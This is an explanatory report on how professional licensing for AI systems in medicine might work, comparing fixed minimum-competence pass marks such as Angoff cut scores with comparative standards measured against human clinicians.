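# Licensing AI Systems for Professional Work: Minimum Competence and Comparative Performance

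## What a professional license is, and what it would mean to give one to an AI system

A professional license is a government's permission to do work that is illegal without it. In the United States, the states issue most licenses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 21.6 percent of employed Americans held a license in 2025, including 71.3 percent of people in health care practitioner and technical occupations and 59.8 percent of people in legal ones. A typical licensing system requires candidates to study at an approved school, pass an examination and often work under supervision for a time. It also limits what license holders may do and lets the state revoke their licenses.

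Some physicians, health policy researchers and lawmakers now want to license AI systems in a similar way. Most of the proposals concern medicine, where software already does a little of the work. Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, and on November 24, 2026 a state office posted draft rules for clinical AI more broadly, as Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reported. The AMA, the country's largest physicians' association, opposes licensing AI systems as physicians. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI".

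### What stands behind one prescription

When a hospital physician prescribes oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, for a patient recovering from surgery, several bodies have been involved in that order before a pharmacist fills it. Their roles are easy to confuse.

State medical boards issue physicians' licenses. Vermont Statutes' *Definitions* (2020) calls a license "an individual, nontransferable authorization to carry on an activity", based on qualifications such as approved schooling or an examination, and adds that practicing without one is unlawful. Therefore, only license holders may use the title or do the work.

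The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) describes certification as always voluntary. People without it may do the work, but they may not call themselves certified. Physicians usually hold both a state license and a board certification from the private body for their specialty. The law lets a physician without board certification prescribe oxycodone, although an employer might not allow it.

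A credential's name does not reliably show whether it is a license. A "certified nurse aide" needs that credential to work in a federally regulated nursing facility, so the National Governors Association considers it effectively a license. Likewise, a proposal to certify an AI system is a proposal to license it if the system could not lawfully do the work without the certificate.

Registration in its simplest form means putting a name, an address and a description of services on a government list, with no proof of skill. Prescribing controlled substances such as oxycodone involves a stricter form, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can refuse or revoke. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Persons entitled to issue prescriptions* (2025), only an "individual practitioner" may prescribe these drugs, and that practitioner needs state authority and, with some exemptions, a DEA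 registration.

A physician also needs clinical privileges to practice in a hospital. The glossary of the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB's *Appendix A*) defines these as a health care entity's own authorization for a practitioner to provide services there. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2019) requires a hospital's medical staff to examine each candidate's credentials, appraise members periodically and apply written criteria to each request for privileges. A companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) forbids a hospital to make privileges depend solely on certification by a specialty body. Patient care must follow the orders of someone working within the privileges granted, according to NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), so a license alone does not allow a physician to order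 oxycodone for a hospital patient. In an NPDB example, a hospital's bylaws require board certification, and the hospital automatically revokes a physician's privileges when the certification expires. The physician is still licensed and may still prescribe oxycodone in an office outside the hospital.

Through product approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug such as oxycodone and for which uses the company may promote it. A physician may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a use not listed on its label, because that choice is part of medical practice. According to the legal blog Balkinization (2018), the general maxim is that the federal government regulates medical products and the states regulate medical practice.

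AI software has so far come in on the product side of that line, as a medical device. A bill in Congress would let it count as a practitioner too. Legilist's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) explains that pharmacists may currently dispense certain drugs only on a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer them. AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces the two conditions under which an AI system would qualify as such a practitioner: a state statute must authorize it to prescribe the drug, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorized the system. The bill thus treats permission to practice and approval of the product as separate requirements. It would change only one subsection of food and drug law, and the separate rule on controlled substances would still require an individual practitioner, so a qualifying AI system could apparently prescribe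 a blood pressure pill but not oxycodone.

### The parts of human licensure and the risks they address

Accredited education comes first because an examination can test only a sample of what a professional needs to know. No one tests a new physician on every drug interaction, so the state infers the untested knowledge from years at an approved school together with the test result. This requirement was at issue in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court case that settled the states' power to license physicians and that the National Governors Association cites as the foundation of the system. The Court upheld the state's licensing law against Frank Dent, whose diploma the state board of health had refused because it did not consider his college reputable.

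Schools differ in quality, however, and have reasons to pass their own students, so every candidate also takes a common examination. For most American physicians this is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which the Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners run in three steps. Step 1 covers the sciences underlying medicine, and Step 2 covers clinical knowledge. Step 3, which candidates usually take early in their hospital training, tests whether they can manage patients without supervision. Candidates take the whole exam on a computer, and it consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, with some simulated cases in Step 3. In 2021 the sponsors dropped the only part that used actors as patients.

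Lawyers take a bar exam, which each state sets or adopts. Most states adopted the Uniform Bar Examination, a two-day test with 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two tasks in which the candidate drafts a document, such as a memo, from a supplied file. A redesigned successor, the NextGen exam, was scheduled to begin in July 2026.

A candidate can know the right dose of oxycodone and still fail to notice that a patient is already too drowsy to take it safely. Supervised practice helps candidates learn to apply what they know, and lets a supervisor catch their early mistakes. States require at least a year of residency, the paid hospital training that follows medical school, before they grant a full medical license, and most physicians do three years or more. But most states require no supervised practice for new lawyers, who may take on a client the day after being sworn in. So a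 licensing system can omit supervised practice if the state trusts the exam enough or worries less about beginners' mistakes.

Character and fitness reviews assess whether applicants can be trusted to practice, which knowledge tests cannot measure. A physician who sells oxycodone prescriptions for cash may know the pharmacology well. Bar authorities ask applicants about criminal records, unpaid debts and academic misconduct, and investigate the answers. Medical boards ask similar questions, and also ask whether a condition such as addiction impairs the applicant's ability to practice.

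Scope-of-practice rules are meant to stop competent professionals from working beyond their competence. An American physician's license covers all of medicine, so a dermatologist may lawfully manage a surgical patient's pain or even operate. The main barriers are limits on hospital privileges, insurers and the dermatologist's own judgment. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have a narrower scope, often tied to an agreement with a supervising or collaborating physician. The AI proposals borrow more from their rules than from those for physicians.

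Licenses have to be renewed because professional knowledge goes out of date. A physician who trained in the late 1990s learned things about the safety of opioids that turned out to be badly wrong. But renewal is one of the weaker parts of the licensing system. States generally renew a license if the physician pays a fee and shows proof of continuing education, so a physician can keep a license for a whole career without taking another licensing exam. The periodic knowledge tests that physicians do take are for maintaining board certification, which is separate from the license.

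Discipline addresses problems that the earlier checks missed. A state board investigates complaints and can fine a physician, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the license. Boards report these actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential database created by Congress that licensing boards and hospitals in other states can search. This makes it harder for a physician disciplined for overprescribing in one state to start afresh in another.

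### Two proposals for licensing clinical AI

The reasons for licensing an occupation apply only partly to software. Nebraska's code, which the National Governors Association quotes, considers licensure most appropriate when the work can do the public enough harm to justify it, practitioners work too independently to be closely supervised, their scope of practice is clear enough to distinguish from other professions', and their tasks are not mostly things that anyone may do. Software that prescribes oxycodone on its own clearly meets the first two conditions. A general-purpose chatbot fits the other two badly, because anyone may explain what oxycodone does, and there is no clear line between that and advising a particular patient to take it.

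The first of the two main academic proposals responds to problems with regulating medical AI as a product. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) notes that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. Generative models, which produce text or other output in response to open-ended requests, are a poor fit for device review. Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, describes three mismatches the paper identifies. Device review examines a fixed algorithm once, while developers keep updating generative models. It expects a narrow label, such as classifying high-risk lung lesions, while the same generative model might read a scan, dose a drug and counsel a patient. It also assumes that one manufacturer is in control, which is often untrue when one company builds a model, another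 adapts it and a third supplies plug-ins.

Bressman and colleagues propose that the developer apply for a license for the base model, which would then be treated much as states treat a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Their table, reprinted by Penn LDI (the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute), matches the parts as follows.

| Part of licensure | Human clinician | Generative AI |
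|---|---|---|
| Before the license | Accredited degree, national board exams, supervised clinical training | Technical validation against predefined competencies (AI "board exams"), then a supervised pilot in an accredited center (an AI "residency") |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patient groups and degree of autonomy; supervision agreements for some professions | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy; guidance on clinician oversight for each function |
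| Institutional credentialing | Health system grants privileges, reviews outcomes, can suspend | Health system's AI committee vets the model on site, sets local privileges, can deactivate it |
| Continuing oversight | Continuing education; knowledge tests for board certification | Yearly rerun of updated benchmarks; clinical performance reports to the board |
| Discipline and liability | State board can fine, suspend, revoke or order retraining; reports go to the National Practitioner Data Bank; clinicians, health systems and manufacturers may be liable | Digital board can impose probation, require patches, suspend or revoke; public database of disciplined models; liability shifts from clinician and institution to developer as autonomy grows |

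The two columns match less closely than the table's layout suggests. The AI column is stricter in requiring yearly retesting and a public disciplinary record. The table has no row for character and fitness. That may be reasonable, since a model has no criminal record to check, but the review is meant to guard against practitioners who know the right answer and do something else, and software may pose the same risk.

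Bressman and colleagues would prefer to put a new federal digital licensing board in charge. They also sketch a version that uses existing institutions. The FDA would still assess systems before they enter the market, so that developers need not apply to 50 states, and state medical boards would handle oversight and discipline. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye were friendly but noncommittal in an editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They called the licensing idea "a clever thought experiment," doubted that some central review of each model's potential for harm could be avoided, and left open whether anyone could build a board with the necessary expertise.

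Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, focus more narrowly on agents that make decisions about care "without per-case clinician review". They base their case partly on the shortage of physicians. Bergman told Penn LDI in an interview that tools that help existing clinicians work faster can stretch the supply only so far, whereas systems that handle a defined part of care on their own would add to it.

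Bergman's example in that interview is a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI system first has to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three USMLE steps and pass any relevant specialty exams. It then works in the clinic under the supervision of human clinicians, who review its cases, until it has performed adequately on a set number of patients. It receives a license only after this supervised period. The license covers a defined scope in that one setting and must be renewed every year or two. It might let the system take histories and recommend next steps, "but not prescribe without a clinician".

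The licensing body would be a new Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the US Department of Health and Human Services. Congress would create it and fund it with fees from developers. Its decisions on competence would bind the states, which would keep control of matters such as scope of practice and supervision.

The underlying idea predates both papers. By 2019, researchers had suggested that regulators of medical AI borrow from the rules for physicians as well as those for devices.

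The two proposals set different standards for passing. Bressman and colleagues ask for "minimum performance thresholds", according to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025). This is a minimum competence standard, or floor, a fixed level that every candidate must reach however others perform. Bergman also speaks of a "federal competency floor", but sets it at the median of human test-takers. That makes it a comparative standard, which measures the system against a specified group of people on the same task. About half of human candidates score below the median by definition, and most of those still pass and go on to practice. A model bill for state legislatures is also comparative. It would grant a company a full license once its AI service matched "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when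 the machine holds the license?* (2026). Before anyone lets an AI system write the oxycodone prescription, someone has to decide whether it must reach a fixed level of competence or do at least as well as the people who write those prescriptions now.

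## Minimum competence: how a licensing exam sets its pass mark

A licensing body needs a numerical pass mark to hold candidates to a fixed level of competence. Measurement specialists distinguish the performance standard, which describes the least a practitioner must be able to do, from the cut score, the exam score that separates passing from failing. People who agree on the performance standard can still disagree about which cut score corresponds to it.

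A norm-referenced pass mark depends on how other candidates did. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) gives the example of a mark one standard deviation (a measure of the spread of scores) below the group's average. With a criterion-referenced pass mark, whether candidates pass depends only on what they can do, so in principle everyone can pass. Norm referencing suits a contest for a limited number of places, but it suits licensing poorly because a weak group of candidates would lower the pass mark and patients would get worse physicians.

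The gap between the two can be large. On the USMLE's Step 2 clinical knowledge exam, first-time takers from US and Canadian medical schools averaged 249 in 2023–24, with a standard deviation of 15, according to score guidelines from USMLE (2024). A pass mark one standard deviation below that average would be 234 and would fail about one in six of them. The actual pass mark is 218, and only 2 to 4 percent of the students in the guidelines' three-year table scored below it. The median in that table is 250, so if Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's proposed requirement for clinical AI used this group, an AI system would need about 32 points more than a physician does.

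### From an imagined candidate to a cut score

Criterion-referenced methods usually start from a "minimally competent candidate", an imaginary person who only just deserves a license. For its NextGen bar exam, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) brought together 84 judges, lawyers and teachers from 40 of the states and territories that license lawyers. According to Smith (2025), an NCBE executive, such panelists often begin by picturing an ideal lawyer, and facilitators had to steer them back to what is needed to protect the public.

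After a full day, the panelists had described someone who can provide "minimally safe and competent legal services to the public". This candidate handles routine, uncontested matters with little supervision and spots the main legal issues, but may miss subtler ones. They thought the candidate would still need supervision when writing to courts or giving clients risky advice. Most states require no supervised practice, so a new lawyer who exactly fits the description may do both alone.

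The most common way to turn such a description into a pass mark is the Angoff method, which the testing researcher William Angoff sketched in a few sentences in 1971. Step 1 of the USMLE uses it, according to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*.

1. A panel of experts agrees on a description of the minimally competent candidate.
2. Each judge reads every question and estimates how many out of 100 such candidates would answer it correctly.
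3. In many versions, the judges then discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did, and revise.
4. The organizers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages. The total is the number of correct answers they expect from a minimally competent candidate, and it becomes the recommended cut score.

Suppose four physicians judge a five-question test on prescribing oxycodone. Each entry is the percentage of minimally competent candidates the judge expects to answer correctly.

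| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that a patient is too drowsy for another dose | 90 | 85 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Usual starting dose | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Dangerous drug combinations | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Dose for a patient with kidney disease | 50 | 40 | 65 | 45 | 50 |
| Switching a patient from morphine | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
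| Expected correct answers out of 5 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 3.10 | 3.15 |

The cut score is 3.15 out of 5, or 63 percent. Scores are whole numbers, so the organizers round up and require four correct answers. Judge B alone would have required three and Judge C four, so a candidate with three correct answers could pass or fail depending on who sat on the panel.

Under this method, judges estimate how hard each question is, but not how dangerous a wrong answer would be. The kidney question lowers the cut score because many borderline candidates would miss it, although the same mistake in a hospital could kill someone. Ebel's method, which Cizek also describes, partly addresses this by having judges sort questions by importance as well as difficulty, so they can require a higher success rate on the essential ones.

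Real panels can disagree more than these four judges do. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, had ten faculty members at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates judge a 120-question exam. The most lenient judge's estimates averaged 59 percent, which would require about 71 correct answers to pass, and the strictest judge's averaged 81 percent, which would require about 97. The panel's average was 69 percent. The judges' estimates correlated only moderately (0.44) with the share of students who answered each question correctly.

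The researchers gave five language models the same task. The models' average, 68.9 percent, was almost identical to the faculty's, and the models differed less among themselves than the faculty did. Using models could therefore make standard setting cheaper. But their agreement with the faculty doesn't show that competence begins at 69 percent, because both groups worked from the same partly circular description of the borderline student, which defined the student as someone who struggles to score above the cut-off.

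### The floor as a policy choice

A standard-setting panel only recommends a pass mark, and for the USMLE a management committee sets it. The committee's members include people with state medical board experience, medical school and residency faculty, practicing physicians, residents and members of the public. It reviews each Step's pass mark every three or four years. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) lists what the committee considered when it raised the mark from 214 to 218: recommendations from outside panels of physicians and educators, surveys of groups such as residency directors and examinees, trends in candidates' performance, and data on score precision.

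The other pass marks have risen too. Step 1 went from 194 to 196 in January 2022, according to USMLE's *Change to Step 1 Passing Standard begins January 26, 2022* (2021), and since then candidates have received only a pass or a fail. Step 3 went from 198 to 200 in January 2024 (USMLE, 2023). These scores aren't percentages. According to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*, candidates usually need to answer about 60 percent of questions correctly to pass, and there is no set percentage who must fail. But the committee looks at performance trends before moving the mark, so even a criterion-referenced standard involves a little norm referencing.

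The bar exam makes the policy choice easier to see, because many jurisdictions give the same exam but require different scores. NCBE's list of passing scores for the Uniform Bar Examination ranges from 260 in Minnesota, Utah and six other states to 270 in Texas, Pennsylvania and many others. New York requires 266. A candidate who scores 265 therefore passes in Minnesota but not in New York, although routine legal work, such as an uncontested divorce, presumably takes about the same skill in both states.

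Cut scores also change for reasons other than the difficulty of legal work. Alaska lowered its cut score from 280 to 270 in February 2023, according to NCBE, and Utah lowered its score from 270 to 260 that July, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. North Carolina, Oregon and Washington temporarily lowered theirs during the pandemic.

The move to the NextGen exam gave every jurisdiction a reason to reconsider its pass mark. NCBE recommended a cut score between 610 and 620 after combining the panel's judgments with a trial exam, a statistical comparison with the old exam and projections of how many candidates would pass. *Recommended Passing Score Range for the NextGen UBE* (2025) explains that NCBE gave a range because the decision belongs to the jurisdictions. NCBE's *NextGen Guidance Brief Recommended Passing Score Range* (2025) converts an old score of 266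 to a new score of 616. Washington and Illinois both required 266 on the old exam and had the same research available, but Washington lowered its standard to 610 and Illinois raised its standard to 620, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores*.

Changing the method can move a pass mark substantially. The Korean nursing licensing exam traditionally required 60 percent. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020), 16 nursing professors applied the Angoff method to two practice versions and arrived at pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8.

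Cizek quotes one critic, the education researcher Gene Glass, who argued in 1978 that standards were "either blatantly arbitrary" or rested on arbitrary premises. Cizek's answer, which borrows from the legal idea of due process, is that there may be no true cut score to discover, but a licensing body can still follow a rational procedure, apply it consistently and explain the result. This seems right, and it means that clinical AI would also need someone with the authority to choose a minimum standard. Researchers can estimate how many unsafe prescriptions a given cut score would let through, but whoever has that authority would have to decide how many are acceptable.

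### False passes and false failures

No exam measures ability exactly. A candidate might get an unusual number of questions on topics she has just studied, or she might have slept badly the night before. The standard error of measurement describes how much scores vary for such reasons. The USMLE program estimates it at about 5 points for Step 2, so if a candidate took many versions of the exam without learning or forgetting anything, about two thirds of her scores would fall within 5 points of her true level.

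A candidate whose true level is 223 is therefore competent by the exam's standard, but will score below 218 about one time in six and fail, which is a false failure. Someone whose true level is 213 has about the same chance of a false pass. Retakes increase false passes. If the second candidate tries three times and learns nothing in between, the chance of passing at least once is about 42 percent.

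Moving the cut score makes one error less likely and the other more likely. If the committee raised it to 223, the candidate at 213 would pass only about one time in forty, but the competent candidate at 223 would fail half the time.

Kassab and colleagues lowered their cut score by one standard error, from about 69 percent to about 65, to allow for measurement error. A licensing body more concerned about unsafe prescribing than about failing competent candidates could raise its cut score by the same margin instead.

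An AI system can answer tens of thousands of questions, far more than a person can in an exam that lasts only a day or two. Quadrupling the number of questions roughly halves the measurement error. But a developer can also test a hundred versions and submit the one that happened to score best, so a board would need to test the submitted version on new questions before licensing it.

### When strength in one area offsets weakness in another

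Compensatory scoring adds a candidate's results into one total, so a strong area can make up for a weak one. Conjunctive scoring requires the candidate to pass every part. The USMLE uses both. Step 3 combines simulated cases and multiple-choice questions into a single score, but a physician must pass all three Steps, so strong performance on Step 1 can't make up for failing Step 3.

If ten questions on a 100-question exam concern opioids and the cut score is 60, a candidate can get all ten wrong and still pass by answering two thirds of the others correctly. Licensing bodies tolerate this partly because people who are good at one subject tend to be good at others. Someone who has learned cardiology and kidney disease well at an approved school has probably learned something about opioids too.

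That inference is much weaker for an AI system. In *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025) note that general-purpose models had done very well on written medical exams, including one in ophthalmology. Such models did poorly when the researchers gave them photographs of the retina. A combined score for the two tasks could have hidden this failure.

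Under conjunctive scoring, each extra part gives a competent candidate another chance to fail by bad luck. If the candidate has a 95 percent chance of passing each of ten independent parts, the chance of passing all ten is only about 60 percent. For people, that is a good reason not to divide an exam too finely. For software, a board can make each part long enough that luck hardly matters, so conjunctive scoring has less of a drawback, and it is also more useful. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's proposal is only partly conjunctive. It requires an AI system to reach the median on each Step, but a system ignorant of opioids could still do so by scoring well on the rest of the Step.

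### A floor for a machine

The FDA has already helped set a conjunctive floor for IDx-DR, an AI system that works without a clinician checking its answers. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on its design.

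The floor covered both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent, with a 2.5 percent risk of error on each. Its targets were higher, at 85 and 82.5 percent. The researchers attribute these figures partly to regulatory requirements and partly to the number of patients they expected to enroll, so practical considerations helped set this floor too.

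Both parts had to succeed because a system that flagged everyone would have perfect sensitivity but be useless. A system with 60 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would have a respectable average but still miss two in every five people with the disease.

The trial enrolled 900 people in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. An outside company locked the software so that IDx couldn't change it. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the system's answers.

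Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2). Its specificity, adjusted for the trial's deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients, was 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7). The system clearly exceeded the floor. The evidence that it met the higher sensitivity target is weaker, because the estimate is above 85 percent but the interval extends well below that.

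Forty people lacked a completed grading from the specialist center. When the researchers assumed that the system had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent, but the lower end of its interval was 76.7 percent, still above 75 percent. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA had authorized in any field of medicine.

This floor applies to measured performance on the actual task, whereas a licensing exam's floor rests on estimates of how a minimally competent candidate would answer. The trial tested the system on patients like those it would later be used on, with the kind of staff who would operate it. That was possible because the task is narrow and a specialist center can supply a trustworthy answer for each patient. Neither is true of a system that manages pain after surgery, where two good physicians might choose different doses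 for the same patient.

Hunt and colleagues applied a similar standard to general-purpose models. They say regulators now expect the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. In February 2025, they tested models from OpenAI, xAI and Google on a public set of images from 874 eye examinations. For models with an adjustable threshold for flagging disease, they changed the threshold until sensitivity met the standard, and then checked specificity.

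The best model, GPT-4o, reached 88 percent sensitivity but only 63 percent specificity. At that rate, it would have wrongly referred about 250 of the 684 people without the disease. GPT-4o-mini and Grok 2 had specificities below 30 percent. Even these results may overstate the models' performance, because the images were public and could have been in their training data, and because the reference grading was less rigorous than in the IDx-DR trial. The models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they do show how a two-part floor rejects a system that meets one requirement by sacrificing the other.

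### How many cases a floor requires

A sensitivity of 87 percent may be acceptable in a screening test that patients repeat. The tolerable error rate would be far lower where a mistake could result in a fatal overdose, and low error rates are hard to demonstrate.

If an AI system writes *n* prescriptions and reviewers find no serious errors, its true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p*, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, is the value at which that chance equals 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

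| Cases with no serious errors | 95 percent upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Three hundred prescriptions without a serious error show only that a system's rate of serious errors is probably below 1 percent. At a rate just under that, a system writing a million prescriptions a year would make nearly 10,000 serious errors. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prescriptions with no serious errors, or roughly 4,700 with one.

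In the IDx-DR trial, the system flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form of the disease. An exact calculation puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 17 percent, so the result is compatible with missing one in six such patients. Later trials have not been vastly larger. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report on three studies of another system with just over 1,200 patients in total. Even a flawless record on 1,200 cases would establish only that the miss rate is below 1 in 400.

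States rely on schooling, exams and supervision to judge whether a new physician can prescribe safely, and none requires 3,000 consecutive safe prescriptions. An evaluator has less reason to trust such indirect evidence about an AI system, and so needs more direct evidence from cases.

The cases also have to resemble the future work. If one surgical patient in twenty has kidney disease, 3,000 error-free oxycodone prescriptions include only about 150 for such patients, and the upper bound on the error rate among them is 2 percent.

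## Comparative performance: which human an AI system is measured against

A comparative standard measures an AI system against real people who do the same work, instead of an imagined minimally competent candidate. A licensing body then has to choose those people, called the comparator, and decide how close the system's performance must come to theirs.

### Better, equivalent or not much worse

Statisticians who design medical trials use different tests for different claims. To claim superiority, a developer must show that its system outperforms the comparator by more than chance would explain. To claim equivalence, it must show that any difference is small in both directions. Non-inferiority is a weaker claim than either, and requires showing only that the system is not worse than the comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. The system may be better by any amount.

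Suppose expert reviewers find that clinicians chose the right pain treatment in 850 of 1,000 cases after surgery, or 85 percent. An AI system chose correctly in 840 of another 1,000 cases, or 84 percent. The system did one percentage point worse, but the true gap could be larger or smaller. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points.

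The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −4.2 to +2.2 points. With a 5-point margin the system passes, because the lower end of the interval is above −5. With a 3-point margin it fails, because the trial could not rule out that the system is more than 3 points worse, though it did not show that it is. The trial also does not show superiority, because the interval includes zero.

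Whoever sets the margin can therefore decide the result. A 5-point margin allows up to 50 extra wrong treatments per 1,000 patients, and a developer with a small trial has an obvious reason to prefer it. In its 2016 guidance on non-inferiority drug trials, the FDA tells companies to start from the established drug's benefit over a placebo and choose a margin that preserves a good part of it. For clinical AI, the equivalent starting point would be the benefit of an ordinary consultation over no consultation, which researchers have rarely measured.

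A developer can also meet a strict margin by collecting more evidence. With the same percentages and 2,600 cases in each group, the system would just meet a 3-point margin. Having the clinicians and the system handle the same cases helps even more. If the clinicians alone are right in 50 of 1,000 shared cases and the system alone is right in 40, the gap is still one point, but the interval narrows to −2.9 to +0.9 points.

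If a developer compares each new version of a system with the previous version rather than with clinicians, the system could score a point lower each time and still pass. Drug researchers call this biocreep. The risk is probably greater for software than for drugs, because developers may update software several times a year.

### What each comparator would permit

The choice of comparator can matter more than the margin. In every comparison in the table below, the AI system is right in 84 percent of 1,000 cases, the comparator handles a separate 1,000 cases, and the margin is 5 points. The comparators' scores are invented.

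| Comparator | Comparator's score | 95 percent interval for the AI system's difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone advice line, the only service available | 75% | +5.5 to +12.5 | Superior |
| Median practitioner | 85% | −4.2 to +2.2 | Non-inferior |
| Practitioner using AI | 88% | −7.0 to −1.0 | Fails |
| Specialist | 90% | −8.9 to −3.1 | Fails |
| Consensus of an expert panel | 94% | −12.7 to −7.3 | Fails |

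A system that matches the median practitioner is worse than about half of the practitioners it might replace. In medicine, patients of weaker physicians would gain from switching to the system, and patients of stronger ones would lose. The median is also hard to estimate because nobody ranks working physicians by how often they are right. Evaluators have to recruit a sample, and the physicians who volunteer may not be typical.

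Specialists are a sensible comparator for a system that would replace a referral, but a less sensible one for routine pain treatment, because most surgical patients never see a pain specialist. Requiring specialist performance for routine treatment would exclude a system that is as good as the physicians who treat those patients.

An expert panel usually does better than its members. If three specialists are each right 85 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 94 percent of the time. Real specialists share training and blind spots, so the gain is smaller in practice, but a system that had to match the panel would still have to beat its typical member. A panel can also be used to supply the correct answers, which sets a different standard. In the IDx-DR trial, specialist readers determined which patients had eye disease, and the system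 had to agree with them often enough, but it didn't have to read images as well as they did.

As more clinicians adopt AI, it becomes more realistic to compare an AI system with a practitioner who uses AI. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits in 2025. Some of the clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. A clinic that already uses such a tool could see more errors if it switched to a system that only matches an unaided clinician.

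Adding a human to an AI system does not always improve its performance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74 percent for those who had only their usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may not have known how to use GPT-4 well, and written cases leave out most of the work of seeing a patient. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a professional using AI sets a higher standard than the AI alone.

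Where care is scarce, the most permissive comparison is with the service a patient would otherwise get. This comparison fits Bergman's example of a rural clinic without physicians, whose patients, he told Penn LDI, now wait weeks or drive for hours. If patients would otherwise get no treatment, a system could help them even if it performed worse than every physician in the state.

That argument supports a license only in places where the alternative is that bad. A license based on the needs of a clinic with no physician would be hard to justify in central Boston. The alternative can also change, because a health system that has installed a cheap AI system may stop trying to recruit a physician. And patients with no physician may already be asking a general-purpose chatbot, in which case the AI system needs to do better than the chatbot.

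### The FDA asks about a "median clinician"

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, raised the choice of comparator for these devices. The paper is part of a wider look at evaluating them somewhat as medicine evaluates clinicians. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* identified the comparator as one of the paper's big questions.

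The FDA suggested two possible comparators for many devices. One is the consensus of a group of qualified clinicians, which would represent the standard of care, and the other is "a median clinician in practice". These two standards could be far apart, as they are in the table above. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes another passage, where the FDA suggests asking whether a device does "as well as, or better than, a reference clinician" when both are given the same work. That wording could mean either non-inferiority or superiority, and it includes no margin.

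The FDA also left open whether the reference clinician should be a generalist or a specialist. It said the right comparison might depend on the intended use, with evaluators measuring the clinician and device together in some cases and the device alone in others.

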